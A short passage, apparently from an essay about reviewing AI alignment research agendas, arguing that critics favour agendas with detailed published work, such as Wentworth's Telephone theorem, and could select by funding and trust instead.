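The procedure also gives a critic no way to choose which agendas to examine. The reviewers could turn the Telephone theorem into a formal proof because Wentworth had published a reasonably detailed sketch, and even then no one did so for about a year and a half. Critics will tend to ignore an agenda if only its mission statement has been published, because they have much less to work on. They could partly avoid this by choosing agendas based on how much money and trust each has received, rather than how much its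 proponents have published.
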